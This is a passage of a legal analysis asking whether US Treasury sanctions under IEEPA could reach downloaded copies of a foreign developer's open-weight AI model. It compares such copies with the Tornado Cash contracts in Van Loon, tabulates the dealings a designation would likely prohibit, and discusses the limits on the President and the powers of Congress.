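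Users of Tornado Cash sued, and on 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court covering Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that OFAC had exceeded its powers under IEEPA (Levin, McDonald and colleagues, *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*). The court reasoned that property must be capable of being owned, and that nobody could own or control these software programs, not even the people who wrote them. The programs also didn't fit Treasury's own definition of property (600Camp, *What is “property”?*, 2024). Citing *Loper Bright*, the court refused to give that definition special deference (Mondaq, *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code*).

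The ruling covered only immutable contracts, which Notice & Comment, a Yale law blog, contrasts with contracts that someone can still change. A federal judge in Florida had upheld the Tornado Cash sanctions in 2023. Treasury lifted them in March 2025.

### Is a downloaded model like Tornado Cash?

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't change or recall their copies, just as Tornado Cash's creators couldn't change their contracts. But each copy of the model has an owner. A hospital that keeps a model on its own server can delete it, modify it or stop strangers from using it, while nobody could do any of these things to the Tornado Cash contracts. In this way a downloaded model is more like a printed book, which the publisher can't recall but may still hold the copyright to.

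So *Van Loon* probably doesn't put open-weight models outside OFAC's authority. Treasury would still have to show that the foreign developer has an interest in the hospital's copy. Copyright is the most obvious possibility, but US law protects only works with a human author, and training software sets a model's weights automatically. Courts don't appear to have decided whether anyone can hold copyright in model weights.

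Licence terms might also give the developer an interest. Some licences require little more than keeping a copyright notice. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 also requires the largest commercial products built on the model to display the model's name. A licence that entitled the developer to a share of the user's revenue would give Treasury a much better case.

OFAC might not want to make this argument against ordinary users. In 2022 it said Americans could copy Tornado Cash's open-source code, post it online for others to view and teach people about it, as long as they didn't carry out a prohibited transaction with the service. The code-hosting site GitHub, which had taken down the project's pages, then restored them. Treating a free model the same way would be consistent with that guidance, although running a model goes beyond viewing or discussing code.

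OFAC can still sanction the developer itself, whether or not it owns the weights it has published. Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash and, the following year, separately listed Roman Semenov, one of Tornado Cash's founders.

### What a designation would still stop

If OFAC blocked the developer of a popular open-weight model, Americans could probably keep using the copies they already have, but many other dealings would become illegal.

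| An American wants to... | Likely position after the designation |
|---|---|
| Rent servers to the developer | Prohibited |
| Pay for technical support or custom fine-tuning | Prohibited |
| Pay for access to the hosted model | Prohibited, unless a court decides that the exemption covers answers |
| Pay a fee for finished weights | Prohibited, unless weights are informational materials |
| Host the developer's official download page | Risky, because hosting is a service to the developer |
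| Download the weights from an unrelated site | Probably lawful, though no court has decided |
| Run or modify a copy already downloaded | Probably lawful if the developer isn't involved |

Americans could probably keep using downloaded copies of the model, but companies that have built products on it would want more certainty. Just Security suggests that officials prepare wind-down periods and general licences to limit the disruption. A general licence could expressly allow Americans to keep using downloaded copies, which would also spare OFAC a lawsuit over whether it could forbid their use.

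A designation would do less to stop the model's abilities from spreading. Just Security cites research suggesting that Chinese laboratories adopt one another's advances through published designs and open weights. Blocking one laboratory might slow its next model but wouldn't stop the others from building on a model it had already released.

### Why a new order wouldn't remove the limits

The President can't remove the limits on information and property by drafting a new program, because Congress wrote them into IEEPA. Declaring an emergency gives him the statute's powers subject to its exceptions. Using PAIPA instead wouldn't avoid the problem, because it takes its blocking power from the same section of IEEPA that contains the exemption for information. Better drafting could still help with proof, for instance by making a refusal of inspection sanctionable.

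Congress could change this. After the courts blocked Trump's TikTok ban, Congress passed a law in 2024 that required ByteDance to sell the app or see it banned. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025, rejecting TikTok's argument that it violated freedom of speech. A law against downloading foreign model weights would face a similar challenge and might be harder to defend, because TikTok could stay available under a new owner, while a ban on published weights would leave Americans no lawful way to get them.
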